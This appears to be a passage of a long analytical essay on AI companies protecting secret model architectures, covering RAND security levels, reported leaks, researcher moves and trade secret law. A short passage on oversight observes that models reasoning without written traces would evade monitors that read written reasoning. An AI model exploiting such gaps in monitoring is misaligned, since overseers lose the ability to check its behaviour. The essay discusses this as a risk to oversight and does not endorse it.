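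Publishing brings in little direct income. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher whom 许 quotes, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. The ethicist Mohamed Abdalla calls the transformer paper a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

Secrecy does more lasting harm by limiting outside testing. Researchers who don't know how a company built a model can't reproduce its results or fully check its safety claims. Closed companies still give selected evaluators access, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. The company also loses free technical help, since it has to rely on its own staff to find flaws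 in a secret architecture or simple changes that would make it run faster.

### Open weights and the spread of latent attention

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their model weights for anyone to download, along with a technical report. Releasing usable weights also means disclosing the architecture, because a computer needs this plan of the calculation to run them. The report adds the reasons for the design and the settings that worked.

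In May 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed a technique called multi-head latent attention in its report on the V2 model. When a transformer writes a long answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store can take up much of a chip's memory. With latent attention, the model compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers, stores that list and recovers what it needs from it later. V2 needed 93% less memory for the store than DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

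Other developers took it up at very different speeds:

| Date | Model using latent attention | Time since DeepSeek's report |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | MiniCPM3, a small model from the Chinese group OpenBMB | 4 months |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot | 14 months |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3, from France | 19 months |

A capable team can put a published design to use within four months, as MiniCPM3's did. Companies that took over a year may have been waiting for their next big training run or for more proof that the method works at scale, rather than still learning the technique. Others chose not to use it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of April 2025 kept an older way of saving memory, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their designs, so outsiders can't tell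 whether their models use latent attention.

Developers that release their models' weights also withhold information. DeepSeek scored only 32 on the transparency index, and Alibaba scored 26. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A rival can therefore copy an open model's architecture but still has to assemble the training data.

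A company behind the frontier can benefit commercially from openness, and it has less to lose from disclosure because the leader may already have something better. Wang described open models as a recruiting tool for Meta and as marketing for Mistral, which gave away smaller models and kept its better Medium model closed. He also thought that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the developer of the Yi models had become places where researchers wanted to work.

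### What a secretive leader gains from open rivals

A closed company can use everything that others publish without publishing anything itself. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, both came from papers by Google's laboratories, and any competitor could use them for free. But the reconstruction relied on methods known to outsiders, so it can't show how much companies gained from private ones.

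Wang recalls that the programmer George Hotz said on his podcast that GPT-4 used a mixture of experts. Google researchers, including Noam Shazeer, who later worked on the transformer, had published a version of that design for language models in January 2017. If Hotz was right, OpenAI withheld the details of an architecture it had built largely from Google's published ideas.

To illustrate how this affects a lead, suppose, with made-up numbers, that three companies each increase their training compute fivefold a year and each find new methods worth a factor of 1.5 a year, with no overlap between them. One also has a secret architecture worth a factor of ten and never publishes anything. The table shows how many months the other two lag behind it.

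| What the two rivals do with their new methods | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them secret from everyone | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Publish them | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Share them only with each other | 11 | 9 | 7 |

When the rivals publish, they learn from each other and their effective compute grows faster, so at first they need less time to reach the leader's current level. But the leader uses their methods as well as its own, and its advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. After a little over a year, the rivals are further behind than if they had kept their work secret. Openness therefore lengthens the lead in this example, but only by about two months a year once the initial benefit has passed.

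The leader would gain less from published research if its new architecture were very different from the transformer. Much of that research consists of improvements to transformers, and some of it might not work on another design, so the leader would have to invent more of the supporting methods itself.

The rivals do best in the example when they share only with each other, but that would be hard to arrange because companies that release model weights to attract users and recruits can't keep the leader from using those weights. Open research may also be shrinking. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more openly because frontier companies were publishing less. If more companies stop publishing, a secretive leader will have less research to absorb, but its rivals will also have less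 to learn from one another.

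## Keeping a method secret inside a company

A company that stops publishing still has to keep its architecture from leaking, which is harder than protecting a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so the company can keep the file on a few servers and watch for large transfers. But the transformer's attention formula fits on one line, and an employee could explain the idea in a phone call.

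A method also exists in many more places. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list source code, developers' laptops, chat logs, design documents, abandoned experiments, drafts of conference papers, slides for executives, and the memories of everyone who worked on the method. They found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal because of its size, a protection that a single brilliant architectural idea lacks.

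### How methods get out

RAND's catalogue contains 44 attack vectors, or techniques for obtaining a secret, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing login credentials, breaking access controls and bypassing them. The other five are physical entry, human intelligence (bribery, extortion and getting people to talk), surveillance and other indirect access to data or networks, attacks through suppliers, and attacks specific to AI systems.

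Of the catalogue's vectors, 38 come from an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights. Five of the six new ones depend on somebody seeing, hearing or remembering the method. Examples include hidden microphones, glances at a colleague's screen and friendly technical conversations at conferences. A few overheard sentences may be enough to reveal an architecture, though nobody could steal a terabyte of weights this way.

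The experts RAND consulted worried most about people, but they also thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may also reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

These are informed opinions about what attackers could do, and they don't show how often methods leak. RAND consulted 20 experts, most of them security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research.

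### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels, each designed to stop a particular class of adversary. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Adversary | Adversary's rough resources | Typical new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Standard security, such as software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures |
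| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Disconnected networks, separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work |

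Insiders are in the third group despite their much smaller budgets because they already have access. RAND doesn't recommend a level for every company. A developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

The first two levels are mostly good practice that many AI companies may already follow. Level 3 begins to interfere with daily work, and the top two would change what it is like to be a researcher. At level 4, staff would need approval for international travel and could work remotely only from a few approved locations. They couldn't discuss a protected method on a personal phone, even in an encrypted app. They would have to report relationships that might expose them to coercion, submit papers for review and be searched when leaving secure areas.

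At level 5, remote work on protected methods would end, and researchers could discuss them only in approved secure areas. The company might ban some travel and require staff to live on or near the site. Suitable buildings and security clearances could take years to arrange, possibly with government help. RAND claims only that such defences might plausibly stop most of the strongest states' highest-priority attacks.

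The experts generally agreed that strong security would be expensive but disagreed about whether it would be worth the cost. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for some physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought these were essential against states.

### Dividing up the knowledge

RAND's central principle is compartmentalisation, which means splitting secret knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional company whose training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data, so that her team can decide which data to collect next.

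If an employee needs details of the recipe and the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends only a summary of what she needs. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel. Level 4 adds a second approval and a hidden marker that would identify her copy if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a storage device.

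The procedure works well enough for Dr Chen because she has one clear question, and the answer doesn't require the recipe. Architecture research is often less straightforward, because a researcher may not know which detail matters until an experiment fails, and each follow-up question has to go through the same procedure. Gundlach and colleagues also found that methods interact, so their combined gain can fall well short of what the separate gains predict. If the people working on each change can't see the others' work, they will find it harder to tell which gains overlap.

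A new architecture also affects many jobs outside the team that invented it. The people who write the training code have to implement it, and the engineers who spread the work over thousands of chips need to know which parts can run in parallel. Latent attention, for example, changes what a model keeps in memory while it answers, so the engineers who serve the model to customers have to understand it. Cluster operators may need only the program and its memory requirements, though even those reveal something about the architecture.

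Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only dozens of people at a company need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more need the basic idea. He thought that thousands across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. Dozens seems about right for a change to one component, but a completely new design might require one or two hundred people because it would change more of the training and serving code. The transformer paper had eight authors, but they only had to build a translation model.

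If each person who knows a method has a yearly probability p of leaking it, n people produce a yearly leak rate of about np. The table shows how reliable each person has to be to keep that rate at 0.2, the figure used in the earlier example of how long a secret lasts.

| People who know the method | Highest acceptable chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% |

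Cutting access from 2,000 people to 50 would therefore greatly reduce the risk of a leak, but probably by less than the factor of 40 that the formula gives. People differ in how likely they are to leak, and spies and recruiters would be most interested in the 50 who remain. Those 50 can also explain the method properly, whereas many of the other 1,950 might have passed on only a garbled version.

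AI agents make it harder to keep secret projects compartmentalized. An agent that can read every compartment recombines the information the company separated. Using a separate agent for each compartment would avoid this, but none of them could spot a useful connection between two secret projects. The more a company relies on AI for its research, the more this restriction hinders that research.

### What OpenAI has reportedly done

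Most public information about internal secrecy concerns OpenAI. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) relays a July 2025 Financial Times report on "information tenting", OpenAI's policy of limiting which employees can see sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had clearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds, from the same report, that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and introduced biometric access controls. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also mentions stricter vetting of staff.

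The tenting policy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which doesn't quantify the delay. OpenAI had tightened its rules faster after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. But OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which requires only a model's outputs, so tenting would not have prevented it.

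AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) gives a later, less flattering account, citing five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain critical details of its models.

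Both accounts may be true. A company can restrict access to its most important project while leaving hundreds of smaller techniques in shared code. The restricted project's protection resembles level 3 on RAND's scale, and the shared code's resembles level 1. This would protect one large architectural idea better than the accumulated smaller techniques that probably make up most of a developer's advantage.

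One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, thinks competition will limit such efforts, because AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### Known leaks

Several attempts to obtain secrets have become public, but little has been published about what anyone learned from them. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder took design details of the company's technologies, but reports suggested that algorithms and training data were not exposed. It is hard to say whether a competitor could have built anything from those details.

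In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described this as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the recorder's contents were encrypted and that the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted. The room was for executives, and AsiaOne reports that the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about their visits to Saudi Arabia. The target may therefore have been business plans as much as technical methods.

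Prosecutors have also brought cases elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes one over proprietary information from Google. None of the OpenAI incidents is a confirmed theft of an architecture, but that is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, since the victim still has the original and may never learn of the copy.

### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting methods first

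Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that methods would need protection against foreign states years before weights did. He expected the weights most worth stealing to be those of a future AI that matched human abilities, and they didn't exist yet. GPT-4's weights would do China little good without the methods used to make them. But companies were already inventing the methods for the future system, and a thief could use them in every later training run.

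He estimated that these methods were worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, while US restrictions on chip exports raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold. On this view, it made little sense to enforce the restrictions and leave the methods almost unguarded.

He also believed that companies could protect their methods. Quantitative trading firms keep valuable secrets that an employee could explain in an hour, and AI companies could start by copying their precautions. But he thought only government involvement would be enough against a determined state, with vetted researchers working in secure facilities.

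Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who measured in 1940 how graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, had nothing to check it against and chose heavy water for their reactor programme. Aschenbrenner says this helped doom the German bomb. But Fermi's secret was a single measurement that few people needed to know. Engineers at an AI company have to use a secret architecture every day, and customers use the resulting model.

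Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the known incidents neither confirm nor refute his prediction.

### Are the secrets worth the trouble?

The secrets may be worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed. Mertens and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had a 2.2-fold advantage over Meta, far below his figure of 10 to 100, though their data end in March 2025 and don't rule out a larger gap since then.

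The secrets may also be short-lived. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years. Internal security can't stop a rival from having the same idea. In the earlier example, even if security eliminated leaks and staff movement, inference and independent discovery would still limit the secret's median life to about 17 months.

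The same example can show how much delay from security a company should accept. Suppose a secret architecture gives the company a ten-month lead, methods normally improve threefold a year, and the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If security slows the company's research on methods by a fraction s, it loses s × ln 3 / ln 15 years of its lead each year. The table compares this loss with the average lead that security saves.

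| Effect on the lead, in months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Security stops all leaks and theft | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Security also stops staff from taking the method to rivals | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| Research on methods runs 10% slower | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Research on methods runs 50% slower | −2.4 | −4.9 |

With these made-up rates, stopping leaks alone would justify a 10% slowdown for one year but not for two, because the lost progress accumulates while the benefit from any one secret eventually fades. Precautions would be more worthwhile for a company that regularly finds new secrets, or for one that could guard a single project without slowing the others.

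Aschenbrenner answered that the slowdown is a collective action problem. A company that accepts a 10% delay alone may fall behind its American competitors, but if they all accept it, none loses ground to the others. He considered it clearly better for the country to keep an advantage that grows at 90% of the normal speed than to have everything stolen at once. This is convincing if theft really is immediate and complete. If thieves get only some of the methods, and get them late, a 10% slowdown might do more harm than the theft it prevents. So the disagreement depends heavily on how often espionage succeeds, which outsiders can't observe and companies may not know either.

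### Secrecy and oversight

Aschenbrenner also saw secrecy as a way to make AI safer. He argued that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on safety research at a critical moment, whereas one with a lead of a month or two would have to keep racing. This benefit depends on the leader using the time for safety, and secrecy makes it harder for others to check whether it does.

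OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how secrecy and safety oversight can conflict. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's position that they had violated its rules. Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, notes that the case raised questions about independent testing. A company can't easily let staff decide which secrets to share, but strict enforcement may discourage them from reporting a real danger. RAND recommends whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but for reporting security problems rather than unsafe models.

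Compartments can also keep a company's safety researchers from learning what they need to know. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less, and safety researchers outside the compartment might not know why.

The company could give some safety staff and outside evaluators access to the compartment. Adding ten people to a group of fifty would raise the leak rate from 0.2 to 0.24 a year if the new members were as likely to leak as everyone else. In the earlier example, where the secret's median life was about eight months, that would shorten it by ten days.

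## What researchers carry to a new employer

Limiting access to a method helps less if the few people who know it change jobs. Even a researcher who copies no files will remember the design and other details of the project.

### What a recruit knows

Researchers who change employers can easily bring the idea behind a breakthrough with them, and they also know what failed during its development. "Attention Is All You Need" reports some of this information for the transformer, but for a secret design it exists only in internal records and people's memories. Even a recruit who wants to keep it confidential will find that hard, because advising a new colleague against an experiment reveals some of it.

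Researchers also carry tacit knowledge, skills they have not written down. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, has said that small-scale research is ideal when he can wake up with an idea, code it and see first results the same day. The largest training runs don't work like this, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Improvements that helped a small model may fail in a big one, and tricks that work separately may not work together. Each large run is an experiment with a sample size of one, and the team must then judge which changes helped. People who have been through several such runs probably judge this better.

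Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says that the most sought-after researchers attract other good recruits and bring judgement about which ideas to pursue. This judgement stays useful after the old employer's secrets are out of date.

For a new architecture, the idea matters most, because rivals can't start without it. OpenAI built its first GPT model within a year of the transformer paper, and none of the transformer's inventors worked on it. But the transformer already worked well in small experiments. If a design helps only at large scale, a recruit's most valuable knowledge may be that the large run worked, because a rival might otherwise give up after a disappointing small test.

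Tacit skill affects how long a rival takes to benefit from an architecture that a recruit brings. Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini models, argues in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) that an architecture has no practical value unless it runs efficiently on real hardware. His new company puts its architecture, optimisation and systems staff in one team for this reason. A recruit who knows only the equations would need colleagues with optimisation and systems skills.

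### Noam Shazeer

Shazeer has changed employers three times since 2021. He joined Google in 2000 and improved its search engine's spelling correction, then left in 2009 and returned in 2012 to work on deep learning. Besides the transformer and the mixture of experts, his work includes multi-query attention (Huxiu, *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI*, 2026), in which all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values to save memory.

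He also helped build Meena, a chatbot that Google declined to release over concerns about safety and fairness. In an internal memo, he predicted that such chatbots could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. In 2021 he and his colleague Daniel De Freitas left to found Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023, but the cost of running its models held it back.

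Google brought Shazeer back in August 2024 through a deal reported at $2.7 billion. The deal gave Google non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology and required Shazeer to return, according to Quartz (2026). De Freitas and part of the research team also moved to Google, while Character.AI continued as a separate company. Shazeer then led the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) reports that he has been credited as a key figure in closing Gemini's gap with ChatGPT.

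On 17 June 2026, Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, where he now leads architecture research. *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父* (龙) relays a report that his job covers both new architectures and further development of the transformer. The article also says he had led pretraining for a new generation of Gemini. He has given no public reason for the move, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

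If Gemini used an important secret architecture, Shazeer almost certainly knew it and could have explained it to OpenAI when he joined. There is no public evidence that he did, and OpenAI's later models don't show whether he did. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra's release to 3 September, 11 weeks after his announcement. This was probably too soon for a new design to go through pretraining, later training and testing. GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in Raschka's November chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss, came late enough to include some of his work. But OpenAI's loss had begun to fall faster in early 2026, while he was still at Google.

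Shazeer's second period at Google is also hard to interpret. Gemini improved after he returned, but he had many colleagues and a lot of computing power. Kahn reported that by June 2026, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards. Whatever he contributed did not give Google a lasting lead.

The $2.7 billion doesn't measure what a secret is worth, because it also paid for a licence and a team. It may still have been a reasonable price for the people alone. It is less than four weeks of Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure, and a developer with that budget might pay as much for a group that brought its next model forward by a month.

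### Meta's hiring drive and the new companies

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited heavily for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Reported pay packages ranged from $200 million to $500 million. Anthropic's Amodei said he wouldn't match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta hadn't approached.

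Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* counts 68 publicly reported moves of researchers and technical leaders between frontier developers from January 2025 to 20 August 2026. Meta gained 29 people, including 13 each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lost 18. Another compilation, Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, finds only 41 moves over nearly the same period, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen of those researchers joined Meta in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. These counts are a rough guide at best, but both show a large flow into Meta.

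Hiring on this scale could get around compartmentalisation, because several recruits from one company may each know a different part of a method. Former colleagues also gather at a new employer without a recruiting drive. After John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers followed. Nolan reports, citing Zeki's data, that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind by August.

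Other researchers have started companies. In August 2026, Dean and Vinyals left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. With their departure, all three of Gemini's leaders had left within two months. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor and will supply computing power, according to Fortune (2026). David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, raised $1.1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence.

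Some of the founders want a new architecture. Anil started Core Automation with Jerry Tworek, who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI. The weights of today's models mostly stay fixed after release, and Tworek wants a design that lets a model keep learning from use without forgetting what it already knows. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, is also moving away from scaling up transformers, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Companies like these may find the next breakthrough themselves. They can also pass their knowledge to a larger company when it hires their team. Nvidia hired the team from Essential AI in June 2026, whose staff included Ashish Vaswani, the transformer paper's first author.

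### How often a secret might leave with someone

In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire published retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI for employees hired over the previous two years (Fortune, 2025). If these are the shares still employed after two years, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and 18% of OpenAI's leave each year. About 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave each year, according to SignalFire (2026).

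Suppose 50 people know a secret architecture and leave at Anthropic's or OpenAI's attrition rate. In Zeki's data, 60% of the researchers and engineers who had recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same share went to major rivals here, three to five people who know the method would join one each year. The table shows the secret's median life if these moves were the only way it could leak.

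| Chance that a recruit passes on the method in usable form | 11% leave each year | 18% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 15 months |
| 25% | 10 months | 6 months |

The earlier example of how long a secret lasts set the rate of leaks through staff movement at 0.3 a year. Here, that would mean only one recruit in 11 to 18 passes on the method. This seems low for people who may have spent months working on it, so staff movement could easily be a bigger threat than the example assumed.

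However, the people who know an important secret may be less likely to leave than the average employee. Kahn writes that Google gave some DeepMind researchers special stock options that vest faster, to stop rivals from hiring them away. Recruits may also keep quiet out of loyalty to former colleagues or because of confidentiality agreements. If people leave in groups, the secret has fewer separate chances to leak than the table assumes, although a group can pass on more of it.

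Some companies gain more than others when researchers change jobs. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. A company that attracts its rivals' staff can learn from them while losing few of its own. This advantage may be short-lived, since researchers once rarely left DeepMind.

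### Economic evidence on learning by hiring

Economists have measured how much companies gain from their recruits' previous employers, though mostly outside frontier AI. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves among over 16,000 US companies. They estimated a production function, an equation relating a company's output to inputs such as capital and labour, and tested whether a company's output also rose with the AI investments of the companies it hired from.

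It did, and after adjustment for workforce size the effect was two to three times larger than for ordinary information technology. For comparison, a 2014 study by Tambe and Hitt estimated that companies hiring experienced IT workers could capture gains worth 20–30% of the original employers' own returns on IT investment. Multiplying the two results would be a mistake because the two-to-three-times ratio comes from different data and measures.

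The gains came mainly from hiring people from companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. Staff there seemed to become generalists who could take more useful knowledge with them. If this also holds for frontier developers, strictly compartmentalizing work would protect a method partly by making each employee's knowledge less useful elsewhere.

Companies that hire from successful AI users may already be better run, which would exaggerate the recruits' apparent effect on productivity. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using outside changes in hiring, including differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, and still found the effect. But most of their companies use AI rather than build frontier models, and higher productivity doesn't show that anyone passed on a secret.

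A second study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examines which companies attracted AI staff in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The share of AI recruits going to the top tenth of companies rose from 56% to 73% over that period. Even so, only about 73% of the most central American companies in the AI talent network kept that status from one year to the next, compared with 90% in the network for other jobs. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's centrality went with a market value about 2.3% higher the following year, after adjusting for the size of its AI workforce. The association is modest, and investors may be valuing the company's reputation as much as any knowledge its recruits bring.

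### From a hire to a comparable model

A few well-known moves give a rough idea of how long experienced people need to produce a competitive model.

| Who moved | When | First comparable model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's founders, from Google | Late 2021 | Public test version, September 2022 | About 10 months |
| Mistral's founders, from DeepMind and Meta | Spring 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | About 5 months |
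| Shazeer and part of his team, back to Google | August 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI | Around the start of 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 months |

None of these cases is a clean test, because all four groups could use the published transformer, Google already had a strong Gemini team, and Mistral's first model was small. Anthropic had also trained large models well before it released Claude, so its figure includes time spent on work other than catching up.

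A new employer that already has a frontier training team and enough chips would, at a reasonable guess, need six to twelve months to adopt a secret architecture. The recruit has to persuade colleagues to try the design, engineers have to make it run efficiently, and the company has to test it at increasing scale before the main run. A start-up would probably need longer. According to Dean's announcement in Search Engine Roundtable, Discovery Loop's first tasks were to find office space and hire a founding team.

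Suppose a researcher leaves six months after the leader first uses a new architecture and tells a well-equipped rival everything. The rival would have its own model with that design 12 to 18 months after the leader first used it. By then the leader might have improved the design, and the recruit would know nothing about those changes.

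## Trade secret law, non-compete clauses and patents

If a researcher leaves for a rival, American trade secret law lets the original company sue anyone who steals or misuses its confidential information. In some places, a non-compete clause can also keep the researcher from working for competitors for a while. A patent would let the company stop even a rival that invented the same architecture independently, but the company would have to publish the design.

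The earlier example of how long a secret lasts used yearly escape rates of 0.2 for leaks, 0.3 for staff movement, 0.1 for inference and 0.4 for independent discovery. Trade secret law can lower the rates for leaks and staff movement, while non-compete clauses affect only the staff movement rate.

### What counts as a trade secret

The main American trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and most states have similar laws. The Act protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win a case, the owner must also prove that the defendant misappropriated the information.

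A new architecture easily meets the value test. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, list model architectures among the assets that might take a competitor years and billions of dollars to replicate. The owner must also describe the secret fairly precisely. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, cites legal scholar John Villasenor's warning that a company can't simply claim whatever its poorly understood algorithm is doing as a trade secret. An architecture should be easier to describe than most AI know-how, because engineers can write it down as a diagram or a few equations. A recruit's general skill, such as good judgement about large training runs, isn't a trade secret.

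As reasonable measures, Counihan and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, access limited to what each job requires, closer monitoring of staff who are selling shares or interviewing elsewhere, and sworn statements from departing employees. These roughly match levels 2 and 3 on RAND's security scale. A company doesn't need perfect security, but a defendant could cite careless practices against it, such as leaving a method in a repository that most engineers can read.

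Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as bribery, misrepresentation or electronic espionage. It also covers using or disclosing a secret when one knows, or has reason to know, that it came from theft or a broken promise of secrecy. A new employer can therefore be liable for using what a recruit reveals, even if nobody there stole anything.

The Act allows a rival to discover a trade secret independently, or to buy a product and work out how it was made. If two companies invent the same architecture a week apart, each can own it as a trade secret and neither can sue the other.

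The accuser carries most of the burden of proof in a trade secret case. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned a $40 million verdict that Comet Technologies had won against XP Power. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove someone could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered the claimed secrets.

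AI may weaken trade secret protection. The Act doesn't cover information that competitors could readily ascertain by lawful means. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* expect that courts will soon have to decide how AI changes that test. If a team of AI agents could find an architecture in a few days of experiments, a defendant might argue that the architecture never qualified as a trade secret.

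### What a court can order

A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret. It can also award the owner compensation for its losses plus the defendant's gains, or up to three times that total if the theft was wilful and malicious.

For a company with a technical lead, a court order to stop using the secret usually matters more than damages, which may arrive years later. Judges often limit such an order to the length of the head start the defendant gained. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining*, a 1965 case about precision tape recorders, the Ninth Circuit approved a two-year ban, roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to develop the machine. If a stolen architecture saved a rival ten months, a similar order might last ten months and restore much of the original lead, provided it came quickly.

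The Act doesn't let a judge keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know. Any restriction must be based on evidence that the person is likely to misuse the information.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

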